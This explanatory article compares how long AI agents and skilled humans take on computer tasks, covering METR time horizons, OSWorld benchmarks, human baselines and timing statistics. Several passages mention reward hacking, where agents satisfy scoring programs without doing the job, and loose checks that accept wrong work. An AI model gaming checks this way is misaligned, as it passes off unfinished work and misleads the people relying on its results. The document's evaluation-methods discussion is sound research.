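# Measuring how long AI agents take on multi-step computer tasks compared with skilled humans

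## What is being timed

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop with software tools so that it can act on a computer over many steps. Agents now search the web, write software, edit documents and fill in booking forms, and researchers compare how long agents and people take on such tasks. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026), a study of why agents are slow, reports that an agent took 12 minutes to set two paragraphs of a document to double spacing. It estimates that a person with introductory computer experience should need less than 30 seconds.

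Both figures need some care because the agents in the study ran on OpenAI models from the spring of 2025, and the researchers estimated the 30 seconds rather than measuring it. The gap is more than 24 to 1, so it would still be large after a fair amount of error in either figure. How the gap relates to the agent's ability is a separate question, because research on agents reports two different quantities in minutes and hours, and only one of them measures speed.

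### Elapsed time and task length

The 12 minutes are *elapsed time*, the wall-clock time from when a worker, human or agent, receives a task to when it stops. The *speed ratio* is the agent's elapsed time divided by the human's on the same task. A ratio above 1 means the agent was slower, and here the ratio is above 24.

The time a skilled person needs for a task is also called the *task length*, and researchers treat it as a measure of how hard the task is. A task has a length even if no agent has attempted it. Double-spacing two paragraphs has a task length of at most 30 seconds, whether an agent takes 12 minutes, takes two seconds or fails.

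Researchers estimate an agent's *time horizon* from task lengths and a record of which tasks the agent completed. The time horizon is the task length at which they predict that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The best-known horizons come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results for successive models published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. Some readers mistake the horizon for the length of time an agent can work by itself, and METR addresses this misunderstanding first in its list of frequently asked questions.

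An invented example shows how much an agent's elapsed time can differ from its horizon. A shop wants a program that merges three customer lists and removes the duplicates, a job that would take a skilled programmer two hours. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours delivers a working program in ten minutes. Its speed ratio is 10/120, or about 0.08, so it is twelve times as fast as the programmer. The next evening the same agent receives another job that would take a skilled programmer two hours, repairing the shop's stock database after a faulty update. It tries several repairs, undoes some of them, and stops after eleven hours with the database still broken. Both results are consistent with the horizon, which allows for failure on about half the jobs of that length, but the shop's owner could not have used it to predict how long either run would take.

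Real agents are uneven in a similar way. METR describes an agent built on GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty in a 50% horizon therefore lies in which task the agent gets, and its chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from 50%.

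METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents take fewer actions, look up fewer things, and often write in one go a program that a person would build by trial and error. METR does not publish exact times because they vary greatly with the setup and the company serving the model. The comparison covers only tasks the agents complete, so it would leave out a night like the one with the stock database.

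An agent that runs for thirty hours does not necessarily have a thirty-hour horizon, since a person might have done the same work in forty minutes. METR also counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people, or many copies of an agent, could divide them up. A long task, in METR's sense, is harder to divide. An example is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

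OpenAI measures both task length and running time for the coding agents that its own researchers use. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts tasks by the hours of human work they would require, and estimates that the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For running time, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) a rise from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day, where a workday is eight hours of continuous running. The higher figure comes to more than 45 hours a day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. Agent workdays measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how difficult the work is or how long any one researcher waits for a result.

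Second Thoughts' blog essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the appeal of using human time to measure difficulty. The usual tests of AI systems go out of date quickly. Once models get almost everything right on a test, someone writes a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old. Any task can be placed on a scale of how long it takes a person, so very easy and very hard tests can share one axis. This assumes that a task that takes a person an hour is harder than one that takes a minute.

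That presumption holds only partly for agents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how difficulty for the systems varied with human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose with human time outside that range. Human time is therefore a better measure of difficulty across wide differences in task length than across narrow ones. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is also a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

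### What a test consists of

A language model on its own only produces output. The *harness* is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and a step limit; METR and others also call it a "scaffold". The model and its harness together make up the agent, and changing the harness can change the result even when the model stays the same. Abhyankar and colleagues report an example from OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in desktop applications. Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model released in February 2025, completed 28% of the tasks with a limit of 100 steps. Three weeks later, the same model in a harness called Agent S2 completed 34.5% with a limit of 50 steps. Strictly speaking, a time or success rate belongs to an agent and not to a model, though headlines usually name only the model.

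A *step* is one cycle in which the agent observes the screen or some output, decides what to do and acts. In the line-spacing job, a step might begin with a screenshot of the open document. The model decides to select the first paragraph, the harness carries out the mouse movement, and a new screenshot starts the next step. Elapsed time is the sum of all the steps, so an agent can be slow because each step is slow, because it needs too many steps, or both. The step limit stops runs that are making no progress, so part of the time on failed tasks depends on the limit the researchers chose.

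The *human baseline* is the measured time and success rate of skilled people on the same task under stated conditions. The 30 seconds for line spacing are not a baseline, because they rest on judgement rather than measurement. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as quickly as they can. They have not worked on the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

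A test also needs a *success criterion*, a rule for deciding whether the finished work counts. Without one, elapsed time means little, because an agent that gives up after ten seconds would appear faster than one that completes the task. For tasks in LibreOffice, a free office suite, OSWorld supplies a correct finished file for comparison. METR also builds its tasks so that a program can score them. If the rule is poor, an agent may find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the job, which researchers call a reward hack. METR has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a result.

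### Working through the screen and working through code

Agents operate a computer in two ways. They can use the screen as a person does, by moving the pointer, clicking, scrolling and typing. To see the screen, the agent receives a screenshot, sometimes with a structured list of the buttons, menus and text fields in the window. Agents can also send commands to the operating system, or write and run short programs, and read the text that comes back.

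An agent can change the line spacing of two paragraphs through the on-screen menus or with code. On the screen, it has to select the paragraphs, find the right menu, choose the setting and check that the document has changed. In code, a few lines can open the file, set the spacing and save it. Code is not always available, however. If a booking site offers outsiders only its forms, the agent has to click through them.

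Agents that work through a screen can also fail by clicking in the wrong place. Agents that type commands avoid this error because they don't need screen coordinates, although they can still type the wrong command. In one run by Abhyankar and colleagues, an agent had to make Bing the default search engine in a browser. The planning model correctly output a click on the list of search engines, but the smaller model that turns such plans into screen coordinates kept selecting the wrong part of the window. One such loop lasted 27 minutes, and the run failed at its 100-step limit.

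This partly reconciles two results that seem contradictory: one agent was more than 24 times slower than a person, while others were several times faster. The slow agent was tested on desktop applications. The fast ones were tested on METR's tasks, which are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, where the job itself is writing code. The models, tasks and people also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from having to work through a screen.

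The choice affects the human side of the comparison too. When Abhyankar and colleagues worked out how a person would do each OSWorld task, they mostly left out scripts because they reasoned that a typical user cannot write them. They acknowledged that an agent might beat the human route by avoiding the screen altogether. Such an agent should be compared with the person who would otherwise have done the work, whether that person would use a mouse or a script.

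### What each measurement is good for

Elapsed time affects whether delegating a task saves time. Delegating the line spacing saved none if the person had to wait, because typing the request could take as long as doing the job. Delegating the customer lists saved the shop almost two hours of a programmer's time, minus the time needed to check the program. When an agent works overnight, its running time may not delay anyone, provided the work is right by morning. The time that matters then is the time people spend instructing the agent, supervising it and fixing its work.

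METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, measures the person's time for this reason. Participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script that further trains an AI model, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight. The pilot compares one AI system with another, so it does not measure how much time either saves over working without AI.

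The time horizon matters for how much work might be automated. While agents can complete only short tasks, somebody has to divide the work, assign the pieces and combine the results. An agent that can complete a week-long task takes over much of that coordination as well. But a horizon is measured on a particular set of tasks, and The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI systems can displace. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that their goals may change partway through. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter than those on benchmarks.

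For either measurement, researchers choose tasks that represent real work as well as a test can, and time skilled people on them. They then time agents on the same tasks and work out a fair comparison, which is the basis for published claims that agents are faster or slower. To calculate a time horizon, they also fit a curve that relates an agent's successes to the human times. Plotting the horizons of many models by release date gives a trend, which forecasters extend. The last step is to work out what a given task length implies for automated work, and the answer can be no more reliable than the original choices of tasks and people.

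## Choosing tasks that represent real work

A travel agency could test whether an AI agent books trips faster than its staff by starting with a list of the bookings the staff made last year. Statisticians would call these bookings the *population*, meaning all the tasks that the result should describe. Running the agent on all of them would cost too much, so researchers test a sample, and the result applies to the rest only to the extent that the sample resembles them. The best-known task sets did not begin with such a list. METR, for example, describes its tasks as capturing skills needed for research or software engineering, and acknowledges that it has no rigid criteria for adding new ones.

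Even with a complete list of tasks, researchers have to decide whether to weight them by number or by hours. Suppose an office does ninety two-minute jobs and three two-hour jobs in a week. The short jobs make up 97% of the tasks but only a third of the hours. A random sample of tasks would be almost all short jobs and would show how an agent handles a typical request. A sample weighted by hours would give the long jobs two thirds of the weight, which is closer to what the office needs to know if it wants to free up staff time. An agent that is slow on short jobs and fast on long ones would look bad in the random sample and good in the weighted one.

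### Where the tasks come from

Most test authors write the tasks themselves. This gives them control over the files, instructions and scoring, but limits the set to work they understand. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), a set of long desktop tasks, got about 90% of its tasks from a small group of trained annotators. They learned each field by watching YouTube tutorials, reading official documentation and trying out the software, then drafted tasks based on online discussions and their own jobs. Someone who learned accounting software this way may well miss the unusual cases that take up much of an accountant's time. The researchers also asked a language model to propose tasks. It produced many ideas quickly, but the files it invented were unrealistic and the tasks often combined unrelated operations.

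Test designers also consider what current agents can do when choosing tasks. METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years, according to a note on the limits of its method by a main author of its original paper (METR, 2026). A test made only of tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails could not be used to compare agents. However, METR's selection leaves out much of the easy work that fills a normal day, and the note's author accepts that this kind of selection could bias the result.

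OSWorld, the older set of short desktop tasks, drew on forums and tutorials, which supply problems that people really had. But people post on forums when they are stuck, and tutorials mostly teach beginners, so routine work that causes nobody trouble seldom appears in either. Yuan and colleagues found that complete professional jobs are also rare in public because they involve confidential data and a company's own tools. A forum post may not even describe a job. In one OSWorld instruction, a person asks what to do about a browser that keeps opening at a children's games site. Advice would be a reasonable answer, but the agent has to change the setting to pass.

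Occupational surveys offer wider coverage. Official statistics record how many people work in each occupation and what they earn, and surveys list the duties of each job. Researchers who sample duties in proportion to wages can make a claim about the economy as a whole. But to turn a duty such as "prepare financial reports" into a task, somebody has to supply the accounts, the request and a rule for judging the report, which again requires the test author's judgement.

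Yuan and colleagues used occupational data in the opposite order, matching their finished tasks to the occupation groups in US official statistics and weighting them by wages. Document preparation had the largest share (23.8%), followed by software and databases (17.8%) and finance and operations analysis (16.3%). These shares show which occupations the tasks relate to, but they don't make the tasks a sample of what people in those occupations do. The researchers also asked workers directly. Interviews produced good tasks at high cost, while questionnaires produced few usable ones because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely supplied missing details.

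Records of real work come closest to representing the tasks people do on the job. OpenAI and Google have published success rates on their own internal tasks, which Naam prefers to benchmarks for this reason. However, logs of agent use omit work that people didn't trust to an agent, and what people delegate changes as agents improve. The logs also rarely include how long a person took on the same task. An agent may also fail because the request was flawed, so Naam raises OpenAI's reported success rates to allow for researchers who gave agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks.

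The price of a paid job should track the hours it takes. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. METR's note mentions this result as a limit on where time horizons apply, though its author does not know why it occurs.

### Web search, software and booking

A web search task needs an answer that will still be correct when the next agent takes the test. "Who was the head of the company on 1 March 2024?" should keep the same answer, while the answer to "Who is the head of the company?" can change at any time. Even with a fixed date, the page with the answer may move or disappear, which may make a later search take longer. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data from the internet, according to a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The reviewers also could not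 find a clear meaning for the "IMDB Top 30 list" in one task. Testers can save copies of the pages to keep the answer and the route to it fixed, but then they are timing a search of a small archive instead of the web.

Software tasks are easier to keep stable, because the files can stay the same for years, but they are difficult to score. A programmer can fix a fault in several ways, and a test written around one fix may reject the others. An agent that solved the problem in ten minutes then counts as a failure, and any average over successful runs excludes its time. A test that is too loose passes quick runs that did not do the job. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it updated 53 and removed 15, and said the usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to reward-hack.

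Checking for both kinds of error takes a lot of work. For each task in OSWorld 2.0, a coding agent wrote a first set of scoring tests, two people independently did the whole task, and several AI agents then attempted it. The agents sometimes found approaches that the task's author had not thought of. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a task asks for the shortest walking route. If the scoring program checks only the places along the way, it will also accept a driving route.

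Booking is harder to test because it ends in a purchase. Every run on a live site needs an account and a payment card, someone has to cancel the booking afterwards, and the price may have changed since the last run. The need for an account can be enough to make testers leave a task out. OSWorld began with 369 tasks, but most evaluations use 361, leaving out eight that involve Google Drive because Google accounts cause technical trouble.

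OSWorld's hotel and car-hire examples ask only for a search, but even these are scored unreliably. One asks the agent to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend. Epoch AI found that the scoring program looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. Another asks for cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The scoring program requires noon as the time on both days, which the instruction doesn't mention.

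OSWorld 2.0 uses replica websites instead of live ones. Yuan and colleagues host 31 websites themselves, including copies of email, banking and team-chat services, and each one starts in a known state. They wanted to avoid layouts that change, blocks against automated visitors, and account histories that nobody could reproduce. Replicas also let the agent complete a transaction, because no real money changes hands.

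Measured times depend on whether tasks run on live sites or replicas. Suppose a person books a room on a replica in 4 minutes and an agent takes 12, a speed ratio of 3. If the live site adds two minutes of loading for each of them, the times become 6 and 14 minutes and the ratio falls to 2.3, although neither worked any differently. A check for automated visitors can raise the ratio, since the person may clear it in ten seconds while the agent gets stuck. Replicas remove both delays and make repeated runs easier to compare.

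Replicas can distort the human time too. A person who books every week knows the real site and has card details saved there, but has to learn the layout of an unfamiliar replica. Because a wrong booking on a replica costs nothing, neither the person nor the agent has much reason to recheck the dates before paying. A live test that stops before payment can miss this check too. A replica is usually better for comparing two agents, but the travel agency would want at least a few timed bookings on the live sites its staff use, with the date of each run, before relying on an agent-to-human time ratio from a replica.

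### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld gives an agent a written instruction and a virtual computer running Ubuntu Linux. The tasks are small, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. The median task takes six actions (clicks, text entries or key presses), as does filling the background of an image with green. Only 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions. One of the longest, marking multiple-choice exam papers and entering the scores in a spreadsheet, needs 104. In the original study, the median human time was about two minutes.

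Epoch AI inspected every task and judged the set broadly representative of practical computer work, though most tasks are a small part of a larger activity. Its reviewers were less sure what a score means. An agent can do about 15% of the tasks entirely with typed commands, and can replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. The time on nearly half the tasks therefore depends heavily on whether the harness lets the agent run code. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, and an agent passes them by recognising this. The time on these tasks measures how soon an agent or person gives up, which is useful to know but should not be averaged with times for completed work.

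The reviewers also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, which they consider normal for AI benchmarks. In one, a user says a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little from 260%. The scoring program accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%, so a single careless click can count as a quick success. Other instructions are ambiguous. The two reviewers disagreed about a request to "align" text boxes, which could mean moving the boxes or the words inside them. People completed 72% of the tasks in the original study, so ambiguity can explain failure on at most 28%, but it could slow a worker down on many others.

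Comparisons over time are even harder. The OSWorld team revised most of the instructions and scoring programs in July 2025, and has since changed about another 10% of the instructions. An agent may do better in 2026 than its predecessor did in 2024 partly because the instructions are clearer.

OSWorld 2.0, from the same laboratory, has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times the median in the original. Yuan and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the tasks would take a skilled person more than an hour. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's guide, collect receipts from an email account, match them to bank charges and find an employee's details in an old report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the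 agent should ask about it before submitting the claim.

The expense claim is much closer to office work than changing a zoom level is, but it is unusual even within OSWorld 2.0. Only 10 of the 108 tasks change while the agent works, and only 6 test whether it asks the user for help, while 46 involve combining information from several sources. Research, education and creative production together account for more than 40% of the set, so only a small part of it is relevant to bookkeeping.

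The longer tasks also need finer scoring. OSWorld 2.0 checks about 27 points per task on average, and an agent can earn partial credit without finishing. This complicates timing comparisons, because an agent that completes half an expense claim in twenty minutes has not finished the task, and a person would still need time to find out what is missing.

Researchers can at least name the exact version they used. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a later study, ran the same June 2026 release of OSWorld 2.0 with the same mock websites, but it used a different language model to simulate the user who answers the agent's questions and to judge some of the results. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles, while the later study used Qwen 3.7-Plus, the same model that was doing the tasks. A more talkative simulated user or a stricter judge could change the results even though the files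 are identical.

### METR's tasks

METR built its suite to follow progress from very weak models to very strong ones, so it needed tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks from three collections, which Nathan Witkin breaks down in his critique, *Against the METR graph*. SWAA supplied 66 single-step tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection whose tasks take from about a minute to 30 hours and include simple factual questions to answer from Wikipedia. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that take at least eight hours. Nearly two fifths of the tasks therefore take people no more than 30 seconds. That mix made sense for placing early models on the scale, but it doesn't resemble a programmer's working week.

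In January 2026 METR added 73 HCAST tasks and dropped 15 others, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The revision also showed how much the choice of tasks can affect results for the same model. METR's estimate of GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

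A large suite can also have too few tasks in the range that matters most. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's data fell between one and four hours, the range that the best models had reached in 2025, so each task makes up about 7% of that group. Because their topics are public, a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

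Witkin notes that about 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions, which a model may have seen during training. He could trace 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks that METR used. Of these, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. A model that remembers a solution would probably finish sooner as well as succeed more often, so this could distort a speed ratio as much as a time horizon. A public solution makes a success harder to interpret, though it does not prove that the model memorised anything.

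### How messy real work is

*Messiness* covers the features of real work that tests tend to leave out, such as unclear goals, other people, changing conditions and mistakes with serious consequences. Repairing a payment page involves little messiness if the instruction names the fault and a program can check the repair. It involves more if customers are still using the page, a colleague is editing the same file and nobody has decided what should happen when a card is declined.

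Kwa and colleagues listed five ways in which their tasks differ systematically from real work:

- A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves less room for judgement.
- No task involves working with or competing against other agents.
- Few tasks require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently.
- Very few punish a single mistake.
- The surroundings mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them.

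METR's later note adds that the tasks need little background knowledge, unlike most employees' work.

Kwa and colleagues rated every task of a minute or more on 16 messiness factors. Agents did worse on the messier half of the tasks than on the tidier half, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result because the messier tasks are the most realistic. He thinks the published graph is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers.

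The 30% figure could mislead in either direction. It comes from models dating from March 2025 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do now. Success also falls with task length, so a fair test of messiness has to compare tasks that take people about the same time. However, the messier tasks are messier only relative to the rest of METR's suite. All the tasks are scored automatically and none involves other agents, so even the messier half may be much tidier than an ordinary job.

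METR concedes much of the criticism. On its results page, it describes the tasks as "cleaner" than real economically valuable work and reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. This suggests that some of the gap between test results and real work comes from the scoring, since work can pass every automatic check and still not be good enough to use.

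METR defends its tasks partly on practical grounds, because realism has to be traded off against variety and the cost of building and running the tasks. METR's note also describes a problem with automatic scoring that would be hard for anyone to avoid. AI companies train their models extensively on exercises that a program can mark, so a test of the same kind will tend to overstate how well agents do real work unless it is more realistic than the companies' own exercises.

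The note's author also defends the graph mainly as a measure of the rate of improvement on software and research tasks, and puts much less weight on any one model's horizon. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differ greatly in length. Those for computer tasks that depend on reading the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In a reply to a reader at Transformer, which published his essay, Witkin objected that the tests in other fields have the same problems with realism, and that annotators guessed many of the human times.

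If the gap between tidy and messy work stays constant, agents improve at the same rate on both but reach a given task length later on messy work. For example, if messiness cuts an agent's horizon to a tenth, the gap is about 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if horizons double every four months. If the gap grows, the delay grows too, and a trend fitted to tidy tasks will overstate progress on messy ones. Naam argues from the companies' internal figures that the gap is growing, but results on METR's tidy tasks alone cannot show whether it is. Witkin's criticism of the level of the measured horizons is stronger than his claim that readers learn almost nothing from the graph, because a constant gap would leave the trend intact.

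METR has since moved towards less tidy work. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of models on work that could speed up AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some of the new tasks test judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

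The new tasks address part of Witkin's objection, since human experts score the evaluation designs and a model cannot pass by satisfying an automated scoring program. They also cover a narrower range of work. Designing AI evaluations is real work at METR, but few people elsewhere do it, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would handle the travel agency's bookings.

### A checklist for judging a task set

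- What work should the result describe, and did the authors draw their tasks from a record of that work?
- Does the set count tasks equally, or weight them by the hours or wages they represent?
- How many tasks are close to the type and length of work in question? A total of 200 is little help if only five are.
- Did people who had not written the tasks complete them from the instructions alone?
- Did anyone look for correct answers that the scoring rejects, and for shortcuts that it accepts?
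- Did the agent use live sites or replicas, and which version of the tasks did it run?
- Could the model have seen the tasks or their solutions in training?
- Which messy features are missing, and would they slow the agent or the person more?

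## Timing skilled people

How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. A program's maintainer may fix a bug in five minutes that would take a capable programmer new to the code an hour and a half. Researchers therefore have to decide whom to time before they begin, and the choice can change the ratio of human to agent time by a factor of ten or more.

METR's practice is the best documented, including many of its weaknesses. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of METR's paper on time horizons, used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours.

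### From recruitment to a single number

METR defines "skilled" by occupation and experience. Its contractors have about five years' experience on average, and most attended highly ranked universities. METR tries to give them tasks in their own field. Kwa and colleagues think these people are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, but METR later wrote that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

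The contractors work with the same instructions and tools as the agents, except for AI assistants. METR discarded attempts at HCAST tasks, which make up most of its longer tasks, if the contractor had used a forbidden AI tool. It allowed AI tools on RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems, and Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores there may be too high as a result. A ban keeps AI help from affecting the human results, but many programmers now use these tools daily, so the baseline may not reflect how they would actually do the job.

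METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. RE-Bench problems have no natural finishing point, so people had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR set the length of each RE-Bench task at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The eight-hour figure is therefore a limit the researchers chose rather than a measured completion time.

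METR records the contractors' screens and audio, mainly so that reviewers can catch cheating. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of these recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves how to do things such as forward a network port. A task timed at ten minutes may therefore include only five minutes of work on the task itself.

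This overhead would make up most of the measured time for tasks that take a few seconds, so METR built a separate web application for those tasks and timed its own employees. The clock started after the general instructions and stopped when the person chose an answer.

Researchers need a rule for counting breaks that everyone knows in advance. If a contractor starts at ten, takes 40 minutes for lunch and submits at one, the elapsed time is three hours but the working time is two hours and 20 minutes. The gap grows on longer jobs. Three eight-hour days, from nine on Monday morning to five on Wednesday afternoon, contain 24 hours of work and 56 hours of elapsed time. Elapsed time matters to a customer waiting for the result, but working time is a better indication of the task's difficulty. A screen recording lets researchers report both.

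The skilled person's finished work has to meet the same standard as the agent's. On HCAST, METR uses the target score it gave the contractors as the pass mark for agents too. When people have to grade the work, the choice of graders matters. METR asked contractors and the maintainers of one of its own projects to grade proposed changes to that project's code. The maintainers' grades correlated with each other at 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for the contractors, and the maintainers took 3.5 minutes per submission, compared with the contractors' eight.

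Finally, METR combines the successful times on each task by taking their geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the *n* times multiplied together. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The times usually include a few very slow attempts, which pull the ordinary average up. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted agents' success better. According to METR's note, the ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer.

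### New hires and maintainers

Like new hires, METR's contractors have no colleagues to ask and don't know about earlier faults in the project. METR says its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would take on equivalent work in their day-to-day job.

Kwa and colleagues tested how large this difference can be. They took five issues (reported faults or requested changes) from one of METR's own code repositories and split one in two, making six tasks. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took on all six, and had contractor times for four. The maintainers graded the contractors' work from 0 to 1, where 1 meant they could accept it unchanged.

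| Work | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a file error in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Change a statistical resampling method | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| One part of the divided issue (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The lowest ratio is probably too low, because the work behind it was graded 0.25, which means it still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it.

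These ratios are not a reliable guide to longer jobs. In all four cases, the contractor took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainer. A fixed 80 minutes or so spent getting to know the code would explain that as well as a multiplier would. The largest job took a maintainer 235 minutes and has no contractor time. Adding 80 minutes gives an estimate of a little over five hours for a contractor, while multiplying by 14 gives about 55 hours. Four small repairs are not enough to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

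The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The task involving comments in ten files was among the quickest for the maintainers, but the AI models failed it in all of about 30 runs. That would be surprising for a five-minute task, but less so for one that takes an hour and a half. Contractors struggled because they often didn't know the tools and techniques used in the code, whereas the models knew them but had trouble with the wider context of the project.

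A newcomer's time therefore seems to be the better guide to how hard a task is for an agent, though the evidence comes from one repository and models from 2024. An employer should still compare the agent with whoever would otherwise do the job, because the choice of person can determine whether the agent is faster or slower. If an agent fixed the plotting error in ten minutes, it would be eight times as fast as the contractor (a speed ratio of 0.12) but half as fast as the maintainer (a ratio of 2).

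### People who do not finish

METR calculates human times from successful attempts only, and many attempts fail. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes on HCAST and RE-Bench combined. They give the total number of attempts as 558 in one place and 454 in another, so the success rate was between 51% and 63%. On the longer tasks it was often below 50%.

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Three succeed, after 2, 3 and 6 hours, and the other two give up at the limit. The geometric mean of the successful times is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 6, or 3.3 hours. Counting the other two as eight hours each raises it to the fifth root of 2 × 3 × 6 × 8 × 8, or 4.7 hours. Even that is a lower bound, because both would have needed more than eight hours.

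Statisticians call the two unfinished times *censored*, meaning that only a minimum is known for each. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They can't record how long those patients will live, but dropping them would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis is a set of methods for using these incomplete times.

The simplest survival estimate for the example is the median. Three of the five people had finished by six hours, so the median time is six hours, however long the other two would have needed. Another approach assumes that the times follow a particular curve, usually one in which their logarithms form a bell shape. Each success counts as a known time, and each unfinished attempt as a time of more than eight hours. The researcher then chooses the curve that makes all five observations most likely. In the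 example, this gives a typical time of about 5.9 hours, nearly 1.8 times the figure from the successes alone.

Both calculations assume that everyone would have finished eventually. They also work best when people stop for a reason unrelated to their progress, such as a fixed time limit. Someone who quits after 40 minutes because the work is going badly would probably have needed far longer than others who were still working at that point, but the calculation uses only the fact that they needed more than 40 minutes. Another person may quit because they lack the necessary training, so their time is little evidence of how long a qualified person would take.

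One reason METR gives for excluding failed attempts is that its contractors often seemed to fail because they lacked the right expertise or were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged them to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR accepts that excluding failures still biases task lengths downwards, especially for long tasks, and is less confident in those lengths. The bias is worst when people fail for reasons that would also stop an agent, such as a task requiring a lucky guess.

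When METR measured its human contractors the same way it measures agents, they had a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours. METR had expected about eight hours because it paid them for up to eight. Kwa and colleagues think the incentives made the 1.5-hour figure artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that researchers should still compare agents with these imperfect human success rates instead of a fixed rate such as 50%. An agent that completes 40% of day-long tasks would fall short of a 50% standard but match people who also completed 40%. The argument is sound if the people were really trying to finish, which METR doubts.

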